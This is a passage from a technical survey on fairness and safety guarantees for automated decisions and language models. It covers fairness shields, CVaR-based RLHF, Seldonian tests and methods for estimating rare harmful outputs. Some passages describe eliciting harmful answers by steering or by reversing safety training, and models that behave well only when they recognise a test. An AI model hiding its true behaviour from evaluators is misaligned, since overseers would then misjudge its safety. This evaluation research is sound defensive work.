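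Companies have also been slow to adopt multicalibration. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly by researchers at Meta, gives three reasons. Most methods require developers to list the subgroups by hand, which they often struggle to do. The methods also don't scale, and they can worsen other measures of performance, despite the reassuring theory about squared error. The paper proposes an algorithm intended to avoid these problems.

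### Many decisions about one person

However small the subgroups, a rate for a subgroup is still an average over different people. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, instead average over the many decisions that a system makes about the same person. An internet user sees hundreds of targeted adverts, for instance, and a pupil in New York applies to many public schools at once. The error rate of a person x is:

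error rate of x = E over tasks f of P(h(x) ≠ f(x))

Here f(x) is the right answer for person x on task f, and h is the classifier, possibly picked at random, that the system uses for that task. The system satisfies (α, β)-average individual fairness if, for some common rate γ, at most a share β of people have an error rate more than α away from γ. With γ = 10%, α = 5 points and β = 1%, at least 99% of people have an error rate between 5% and 15%. Someone in that range who faces 20 decisions should expect between one and three mistakes.

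This promise applies to each person, not just to a group, and it needs neither protected groups nor a similarity metric. Any particular decision can still be wrong. Because all tasks count equally, the one or two mistakes made about a pupil may involve the schools the pupil most wanted. Like a promise about chances, the promise is worth little to someone who faces only one decision.

Evening out error rates can also mean making more mistakes about people who are easy to predict. Suppose a system is wrong 2% of the time about half the population and 20% of the time about the other half, and can't do better for the second half. With α = 5 points, two people's rates may differ by at most 10 points, so the first half's rate has to rise to at least 10%. The overall error rate then rises from 11% to at least 15% without making anyone better off.

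The training method keeps a weight for each person in the training data and adjusts the weights to even out error rates. The system reuses these weights to train a classifier for each new task. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi prove that the promise then extends to new people and new tasks, if the training data include enough of both. But their method requires the right answer for every person on every task in the training data, and an advertising platform doesn't know how a user would have responded to an advert it never showed.

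### Fair in expectation and fair in every run

Suppose a system approves each applicant with 50% probability, whatever their group. In expectation, the groups' approval rates are equal. But in a quarter with ten applicants from each of two groups, the actual rates will differ by 30 points or more about 26% of the time. Both the applicants and a regulator who examines that quarter's decisions will see the gap.

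*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) guarantees a limit on the gap in the decisions actually made. Like a safety shield, a fairness shield can overrule the system's decisions, but it enforces a condition on the running tally. For each applicant, it receives the person's group, the model's recommendation and a penalty for changing that recommendation, which might be high for clear-cut cases and low for borderline ones. The shield must keep the expected penalty as low as possible while ensuring that, in every possible run, the gap is within the limit after a fixed number of decisions.

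An algorithm calculates the shield's behaviour backwards from the last decision. A final tally within the limit has a future penalty of zero, and any other has an infinite penalty. For each earlier tally, the algorithm considers each kind of applicant who might come next, chooses to follow or overrule the recommendation, whichever has the lower penalty, and averages these penalties, weighted by how likely each kind is. To limit a gap in approval rates, it needs only four counts (the applicants and the approvals in each group), which keeps the calculation manageable.

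Suppose overruling a borderline refusal now has a cost of 1, while waiting carries a 30% chance of having to overrule a clear-cut refusal later at a cost of 5. The expected cost of waiting is 1.5, which is more than 1, so the shield intervenes now. If the estimated chances are wrong, the shield may intervene at the wrong times and incur a higher total cost than necessary, but the final gap still stays within the limit.

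In experiments on well-known data sets, classifiers without shields were often biased, while those with fixed-horizon shields met the limit in every run. The loss of accuracy was small in most cases, though it was larger with stricter limits and smaller if the developer had already trained the classifier to be fair.

### What the guarantee forces the shield to do

A shield that must succeed in every run has to allow for unlikely ones. Suppose the horizon is ten decisions, the gap between the groups' approval rates may not exceed 20 points, and the first nine applicants all belong to group A. If the tenth comes from group B, B's approval rate will be either 0% or 100%, so A's rate must by then be at most 20% or at least 80%. The shield must therefore have approved at most one of the nine, or at least eight, even if the model recommended approving five.

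It also fixes the decision on the tenth applicant in advance. If the shield approved eight or nine people from A, it must approve the applicant from B, and if it approved one or none, it must refuse, however strong or weak the application. If the tenth applicant comes from A instead, there is no gap to measure, and the shield changed several decisions unnecessarily.

A second problem appears when a company joins several periods together. In this example, the gap is zero in both quarters:

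| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 72 of 90 approved (80%) | 8 of 10 approved (80%) | 0 points |
| Second quarter | 2 of 10 approved (20%) | 18 of 90 approved (20%) | 0 points |
| Both quarters | 74 of 100 approved (74%) | 26 of 100 approved (26%) | 48 points |

Most of group A applied when the lender was generous, and most of group B applied when it was strict. If each group had made up the same share of applicants in both quarters, the combined gap would also have been zero.

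*Fairness Shields* includes three designs for repeated periods, but their guarantees hold only if neither group is too rare in a period. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) gives a counterexample for one of the simplest designs, which reuses the same fixed-horizon shield in each period. A rule that requires fairness "every quarter" should therefore specify whether the requirement applies to each quarter's decisions separately or to all decisions up to the end of that quarter.

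### Nudging the running average

Shields of this kind can also intervene abruptly. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, describe two companies that bid equally for advertising space, so each should get between 40% and 60% of the adverts. Suppose company A has had 40 of the first 100. If the next advert goes to company B, A's share falls to 40/101, just below 40%. A simple shield that had not yet intervened would now have to give the space to A, whatever the system chose.

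An energy shield intervenes with a probability that rises as the running share moves away from the target. For a target of 50% and a running share of μ, it might overrule a decision that would favour the company already ahead with probability 3 × (μ − 0.5)², which is 3% at a share of 60% and 27% at 80%.

The shield's rule determines where the share settles. If the underlying system picks company A 70% of the time, the nudges above bring A's long-run share down only to about 65%. To bring it down to 55%, the shield would have to overrule about 21% of A's adverts when A's share is 55%. A shield of this design does nothing when the share is exactly on target, so it can bring a biased system close to 50% but never hold it there. The researchers' procedure finds the least intrusive shield for a given target range.

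The operator gets smoother behaviour but loses certainty in every run. After an initial period, the running share stays within the tolerated range with high probability, such as 95%, and in the long run it settles within the desired range. The original fairness shields did not have this long-run guarantee. The energy shield's guarantees become weaker if the system's own behaviour changes over time, for example because a developer retrains it.

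### Letting a batch break the limit

Many systems process cases in batches. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) presents a final layer for neural networks. This layer replaces each batch of predictions with the closest batch that meets a limit on the gap between groups. The layer is in place during training, so the rest of the network can adapt to it.

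Suppose a batch has four people from group A with an average score of 65 and one from group B with a score of 45, and the limit on the gap between the group averages is 10 points. The smallest total squared change that meets the limit lowers each group A score by 2 and raises the group B score by 8. In a batch with one person from each group, the two scores could never differ by more than 10 points, however different the applicants were.

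For small batches, Troxell and colleagues therefore replace the strict limit with a penalty on the gap, and adjust the penalty's weight after each batch, as Safe RLHF does with its multiplier. Any single batch may break the limit, but they prove that the average gap, weighted by batch size, settles at or below the limit as the number of batches grows. The theorem doesn't specify how many batches this takes, so an operator can't rely on it for the first hundred.

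The average of the batches' gaps can also differ from the gap in all the decisions together. In the two-quarter example, the average gap is zero and the overall gap is 48 points. The two figures agree only if the mix of groups stays stable. Average predictions have the same limitation, since two groups with the same average score can still have very different approval rates once the lender applies a cut-off.

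### The average of the worst cases

When some errors are far more harmful than others, a rule can set its limit on the worst cases. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in a stated share of cases with the highest losses, such as the worst 5%. If 95 of 100 decisions cause a loss of 0 and five cause a loss of 10, the mean loss is 0.5, but the CVaR is 10 for the worst 5% of cases and 5 for the worst 10%.

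Let Q(q) be the cost at position q when all cases are sorted from cheapest to most expensive, so that Q(0.95) is the cost that 95% of cases don't exceed. The CVaR for the worst share s is:

CVaR = (1/s) × ∫ Q(q) dq, from q = 1 − s to q = 1

When s = 100%, the CVaR is the ordinary mean. As s shrinks towards zero, the CVaR approaches the cost of the worst case, and a limit on it becomes an instance-level guarantee. For values of s in between, a limit on the CVaR can also limit how often violations occur. If any cost above zero is unsafe and the CVaR for the worst 5% is at most zero, fewer than 5% of cases are unsafe, because otherwise the worst 5% would all have positive costs. Safe cases can still compensate for unsafe ones within the tail. One case with a cost of +10 and four with −2.5 average zero, so a system could pass with 1% of its decisions seriously unsafe, provided every other decision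 had a cost of −2.5 or less.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, apply this idea to language models. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, usually the model before safety training. The ideal is first-order stochastic dominance: at every position in the sorted list, the new model's cost should be no higher than the reference model's. Suppose each model gives four answers:

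| | Sorted costs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | −4, 0, 2, 6 | 1 |
| Model 1 | −6, −1, 1, 5 | −0.25 |
| Model 2 | −20, −10, 3, 7 | −5 |

Model 1 dominates the reference model. Model 2 has much lower mean harm but does not dominate the reference, because its two worst answers are more harmful than the reference model's.

RAD enforces a looser condition in training. The average improvement across positions must reach a set amount, but any position where the new model is worse counts as zero. With a required improvement of 5, Model 2 would pass with (16 + 10)/4 = 6.5, and Model 1 would fail with (2 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.25. The theory guarantees a safer model only when there are no positions where the new model is worse, which the researchers say is typically the case by the end of training. A developer can reduce the problem by giving more weight to the worst positions. If all the weight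 is on the worst 5%, for example, the improvement has to come from those positions, and the method aims to lower the CVaR.

The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with seven weightings. According to the cost model used in training, 55% of the starting model's answers were safe, compared with 93% after Safe RLHF, which limits only the average cost. The CVaR version reached 97%, but the version with equal weights reached only 92%, so the gain seems to come from the emphasis on the worst cases. Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version lowered the cost of the worst answers, but its average cost was higher and it gave the more helpful answer less often.

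They also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The CVaR version gave the less harmful answer in 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and the more harmful one in 24.9%; the rest were ties. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. A version that put exponentially more weight on worse answers did better, with less harmful answers in 28.0% of comparisons and more harmful ones in 19.9%.

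The more extreme the cases a rule covers, the less evidence there is about them. Among 1,000 test answers, the worst 5% are 50 answers, while the worst 0.1% is a single answer, which is weak evidence about the next thousand. Chittepu and colleagues went back to limiting the average cost in a later method for choosing among a model's finished answers.

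## Testing whether the promise is kept

The less often a rule allows a system to fail, the more test cases it takes to show that the system complies. A sample of decisions can support the claim that a system meets an aggregate constraint. A single counterexample refutes an instance-level guarantee, but a sample cannot establish that guarantee unless it includes every possible case. Otherwise someone has to prove that violations are impossible, or a shield has to enforce the rule on each decision.

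| Promise | What refutes it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| No decision breaks the rule | One decision that does | A proof, a check of every possible case, or enforcement on each decision |
| Similar applicants have similar chances | Two similar applicants with very different chances | A proof that covers every pair |
| At most one decision in 1,000 breaks the rule | More violations in a sample than chance could explain | About 3,000 independent decisions with no violation |
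| Group B's approval rate is at least 80% of group A's | A ratio in a sample too low for chance to explain | A ratio far enough above 80% to allow for chance |

### What a sample can show

The lender in the earlier examples approved 300 of 600 applicants in group A and 120 of 400 in group B. Suppose it now approves 160 in group B, which raises the ratio of the approval rates to 40/50 = 0.80, the figure in the four-fifths rule. For these 1,000 applicants, the ratio is exact. As evidence of how the lender will treat future applicants, it is only an estimate, with a 95% interval of

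0.80 × exp(±1.96 × √(0.5/300 + 0.6/160)), or about 0.69 to 0.92

The square root contains each group's refusal rate divided by its number of approvals. If a regulator wanted the whole interval to lie above 0.80, the lender would have to approve 183 people in group B, for a measured ratio of about 0.92. With 4,000 applicants and the original rates of 50% and 40%, the interval would narrow to between 0.74 and 0.86. A rule should therefore state whether the measured ratio or the lower end of the interval has to reach the limit.

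When a test finds no failures, the calculation is simpler. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% is about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million decisions. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

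The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Testing 3,000 rewordings of ten questions provides much less evidence than testing 3,000 separate questions.

### Releasing a model only if it passes

A developer can make a statistical test part of the training method. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, call such methods Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, which is acceptable at zero or below, and a tolerated probability of error, δ. The method must then satisfy:

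Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, which depends partly on chance, and a(D) is the model that the training algorithm a produces from it. If δ is 5%, the algorithm has at most a 5% chance of getting data that lead it to return an unacceptable model. A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

1. Divide the data into two parts.
2. Train a candidate model on one part.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper bound on g that holds with probability 1 − δ.
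4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Suppose g is a model's average loss per answer, and the test set contains 20 answers, 18 with a loss of −1 and two with a loss of +4. The average is −0.5, but with so few answers the 95% upper bound is about +0.1, so the algorithm returns no solution. With 100 answers in the same proportions, the bound falls to about −0.25 and the model passes, although one answer in ten is still unacceptable.

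In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues used entrance exam results to predict the university grades of 43,303 students. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. Two Seldonian methods kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%.

They also simulated a person with type 1 diabetes whose insulin doses an algorithm tried to improve. The standard algorithm often recommended doses that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could find better doses with three to six months of data. However, the constraint required only that low blood sugar not become more common on average than under the original doses.

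The guarantee depends on using the test data only once. If a developer keeps training new candidates until one passes, an unsafe model gets many chances to pass by luck. With δ at 5%, the chance that at least one of 14 unsafe candidates passes could reach 51% if the tests were independent.

### High-confidence safety for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the Seldonian method to language models and calls the result HC-RLHF. As in Safe RLHF, the limit applies to the average score from a cost model. A candidate that only just met the limit in training would often fail the later test, so HC-RLHF makes training stricter by requiring the average cost plus a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to stay within the limit.

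The researchers ran 30 trials with a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B, and a δ of 10%, and none produced an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, this result would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. But the researchers resampled the training sets from the same data, so the trials were not fully independent. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test rejects unsafe ones.

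Another experiment used Llama3.2-3B and five limits on the average cost, from 0 down to −12, with one run for each. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. For helpfulness, it rated HC-RLHF's answer better in 55% of cases and worse in 30%.

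HC-RLHF's high-confidence bound is still on an average. The cost model classified about 1% to 3% of the trained models' answers as unsafe. A developer could instead define g as the share of unsafe answers minus a permitted share, so that safe answers could not offset unsafe ones. But certifying a share of one in a million this way would again take about 3 million test answers.

The theorem also assumes that the average of the test costs follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples. If costs have a known minimum and maximum, a more cautious bound avoids that assumption. Neither version covers a change in the prompts users send.

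### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate rare failures with far fewer test answers. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so they define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced a safe answer in testing may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

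They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to grow in a regular way with the size of the set. They fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁴ for 100 queries and 10⁻³ for 1,000, so a tenfold increase in queries reduces the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If this continues, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 queries and about 1.7 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then have about a 2% chance of producing the behaviour.

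The tests used requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%, and 34% of forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text because that takes little computation, but a model could express the same information in many other ways. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, all from the same source as the test set.

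Another approach makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model was 1/2,000 as likely to write each of them. The estimated failure rate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. In 500 answers from the original model, the developer would probably have seen no failures.

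This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. Angell and colleagues also found that testing each query once can be badly misleading. One open model gave a harmful answer to fewer than 2% of a set of harmful requests when asked each one once, but to about three-quarters of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Innocent rewording of a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

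Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate how often a safety-trained model fails when failures are rare. They reverse the change that safety training made to the model's word probabilities, and push further in that direction until failures are common enough to count. From those failures, they estimate how fast the rate falls and extrapolate back to the trained model. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. With about 1,000 labelled answers, they could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000, where direct measurement can require hundreds of thousands of labelled answers. The method needs full access to the model both before and after safety training.

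In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards partly written answers that look more likely to end in failure.

These methods estimate how often a model fails on given queries, but a developer also needs to know which queries users will send. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses real queries from recent conversations with an older model. OpenAI removes the last answer from each conversation and has the new model write a replacement. The study used about 1.3 million conversations. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered its forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before release.

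Across several models, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about ten. The method also reduces the risk that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost all of the traditional tests. But the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI still relies on targeted attacks and other tests for the rarest failures.

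### Proving unfairness with two people

Different evidence is useful to an individual who wants to challenge a decision. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that a requirement is individual only if every violation can be proved from the system's decisions about a small, fixed number of people, whatever it decides about everyone else.

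Individual fairness, as Dwork and colleagues defined it, passes this test with two people. In the earlier example, a lender that always refuses an applicant with a score of 59 and always approves one with 61 breaks the requirement, whatever it decides about anyone else. If the lender uses a lottery, proving a violation requires the two applicants' chances of approval, because opposite results could be luck.

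No fixed number of individual cases can prove that group approval rates differ. If a complainant finds ten refusals in group B and ten approvals in group A, the lender may also have approved ten other people in B and refused ten others in A, which would make both rates 50%. The complainant needs figures for the whole list of applicants, and the same is true of complaints about equal opportunity or equalized odds.

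Ben-David and colleagues also distinguish unfairness from error. If a university rejects an applicant who later graduates with distinction elsewhere, it may have misjudged the applicant. The applicant has a stronger claim of unfairness if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades. The researchers therefore want a fairness requirement to identify who was mistreated, which Dwork and colleagues' condition doesn't do.

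A regulator who counts complaints could still encourage a bad remedy. Suppose a lender has 100 similar applicants and approves only one. The other 99 can each prove unfair treatment by pointing to the one who got a loan. The lender can remove all 99 complaints by refusing that person too, without helping any of the applicants.

### Certifying that a model is individually fair

To certify a model, a developer has to show that no such pair of people exists. Most tools for neural networks check the narrower property that the decision stays the same when only a protected attribute, such as sex, changes. Some also allow small differences in other features.

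A test can involve too many cases to check one at a time. *FairQuant* (2024) includes a test with more than 435 trillion possible individuals, and checking them all at a million per second would take about 14 years. Certification tools therefore calculate the range of scores that a whole set of inputs could produce.

These ranges can be wider than the true ones. Suppose a network adds two values, 31 + 5s and 31 − 5s, where s is 0 for men and 1 for women. The score is always 62, so sex makes no difference. A tool that calculates a separate range for each value gets 31 to 36 and 26 to 31, so it gets 57 to 67 for the score. With a cut-off of 60, it can't rule out different decisions for men and women. Dividing the inputs into smaller sets makes the ranges more accurate but takes longer.

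A check can therefore end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer. *Fairify* (Biswas, 2022) applied an early practical tool to 25 real-world networks. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that the tool verified none, found counterexamples for 19 and could not decide on the other six.

Later tools certify part of the range of possible inputs. In the test with 435 trillion possible individuals, *FairQuant* certified 58%, compared with 3% for Fairify. The share of actual applicants with a guarantee may differ, because many combinations of features may be rare or never occur.

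The networks are also very small. *NNV3* (2026) tests one network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and another with a single hidden layer of 50. It verified 87% to 89% of the sampled cases, each in under a second, when only the protected attribute changed. The share fell as the test allowed larger differences in other features. Language models, by comparison, have billions of parameters.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for changing an unfair network. For each person on a list, the method calculates bounds on how the network treats every similar person. It then solves for new weights in the last layer so that each person on the list gets the same decision as everyone similar to them. The proof covers only the people on the list and those similar to them. The repair also removed, on average, about 96% of the measured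 unfairness in the full data sets and 93% across the range of possible inputs, but these reductions are measured, not guaranteed.

Zhang and Sun aim for fairness across all possible inputs. They start with a network that a tool has verified as fair, which is easy when the network is not yet accurate, and randomly alter the protected attribute in the training data. They conclude that the trained network needs no further verification. But their main theorem shows only that a network is "expected to be" fair after an update, under conditions on the average change to its weights. A developer who needs a proof for every input would still need to verify the finished network.

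A model of any size passes the *Manhart* test if sex is not among its inputs, but it can still use close correlates of sex.

Regulators impose other conditions that apply to every case. In credit scoring, for example, a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking this condition is as hard as checking that small changes to an input do not change a network's answer. Developers can therefore use the same software for both checks, and the same applies to individual fairness.

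A company can also use FairProof to give each customer a personal certificate with each decision, showing how fairly the model treats similar people without revealing the model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) notes that FairProof provides no guarantee before the company starts using the model. According to *Certified but Private* (2026), FairProof also does not scale well to large models, because the time needed to produce the proof grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

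### Monitoring after release

A proof that covers every possible input remains valid when different people apply, but not when the developer retrains the model. A measured rate can change in either case. Suppose the lender approves 60% of group B applicants from one region and 20% from another. If half come from each region, it approves 40% overall. If the second region's share rises to three-quarters, group B's approval rate falls to 30% and its ratio to group A's rate falls from 0.80 to 0.60, even though the lender has not changed how it treats anyone.

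The link between features and outcomes can also drift. In a recession, more people with a score of 60 may default, so a lender's predictions get worse even if its applicants and approval rates stay the same. To detect this, the lender has to track repayments, which may take months or years to show the problem.

Small groups make drift hard to detect. If 400 people in group B apply each year, about 33 apply each month. With a true approval rate of 40%, chance alone can move the monthly figure by about 17 points in either direction, so a fall to 30% would not stand out. Over a full year, the margin is about 5 points. Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. The lender should therefore decide in advance how often to check and how large a change must be before it acts.

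After releasing a language model, OpenAI repeats its measurements on real conversations, which shows how accurate its forecasts were. The largest errors came mostly from imperfect simulation, for example of web searches, and less from changes in what users asked. Using the most recent conversations reduced the errors from those changes. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use, as a warning that it is getting close to a failure.

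Tracking known failures can miss new ones. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to search users' replies for signs that a model has done something wrong. This can find problems nobody thought to test for, though presumably only if users notice them and react.

### Records for contesting a decision

Overall figures don't help a person who wants to contest one decision. For that, the operator needs a record of each case, which should include:

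- the data that the system used, and where they came from
- the versions of the model and the rules in force at the time
- the score, the cut-off and the result
- the chance of approval and the random draw, if the decision was partly random
- any change that a shield or a human reviewer made, and the reason for it

With this record, a reviewer can correct a wrong input and run the same model again, or carry out the *Manhart* test. If the lender decides by lottery, the record might show that an applicant had a 45% chance of approval and drew 0.62, when approval required 0.45 or less. The reviewer can then confirm that the refusal followed the rule. The lender should fix the random numbers before it sees the applications, so that staff can't repeat a draw until they like the result.

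To prove unequal treatment, an applicant needs another person's record as well as their own. Applicants rarely have access to one another's files, and privacy law may prevent the lender from sharing them. A regulator or an independent reviewer could search the records for similar applicants with different results, without revealing their names. To compare groups, the reviewer also needs to know each applicant's group, even if the model never uses it. The operator can store that information separately, available for audits but not for decisions.
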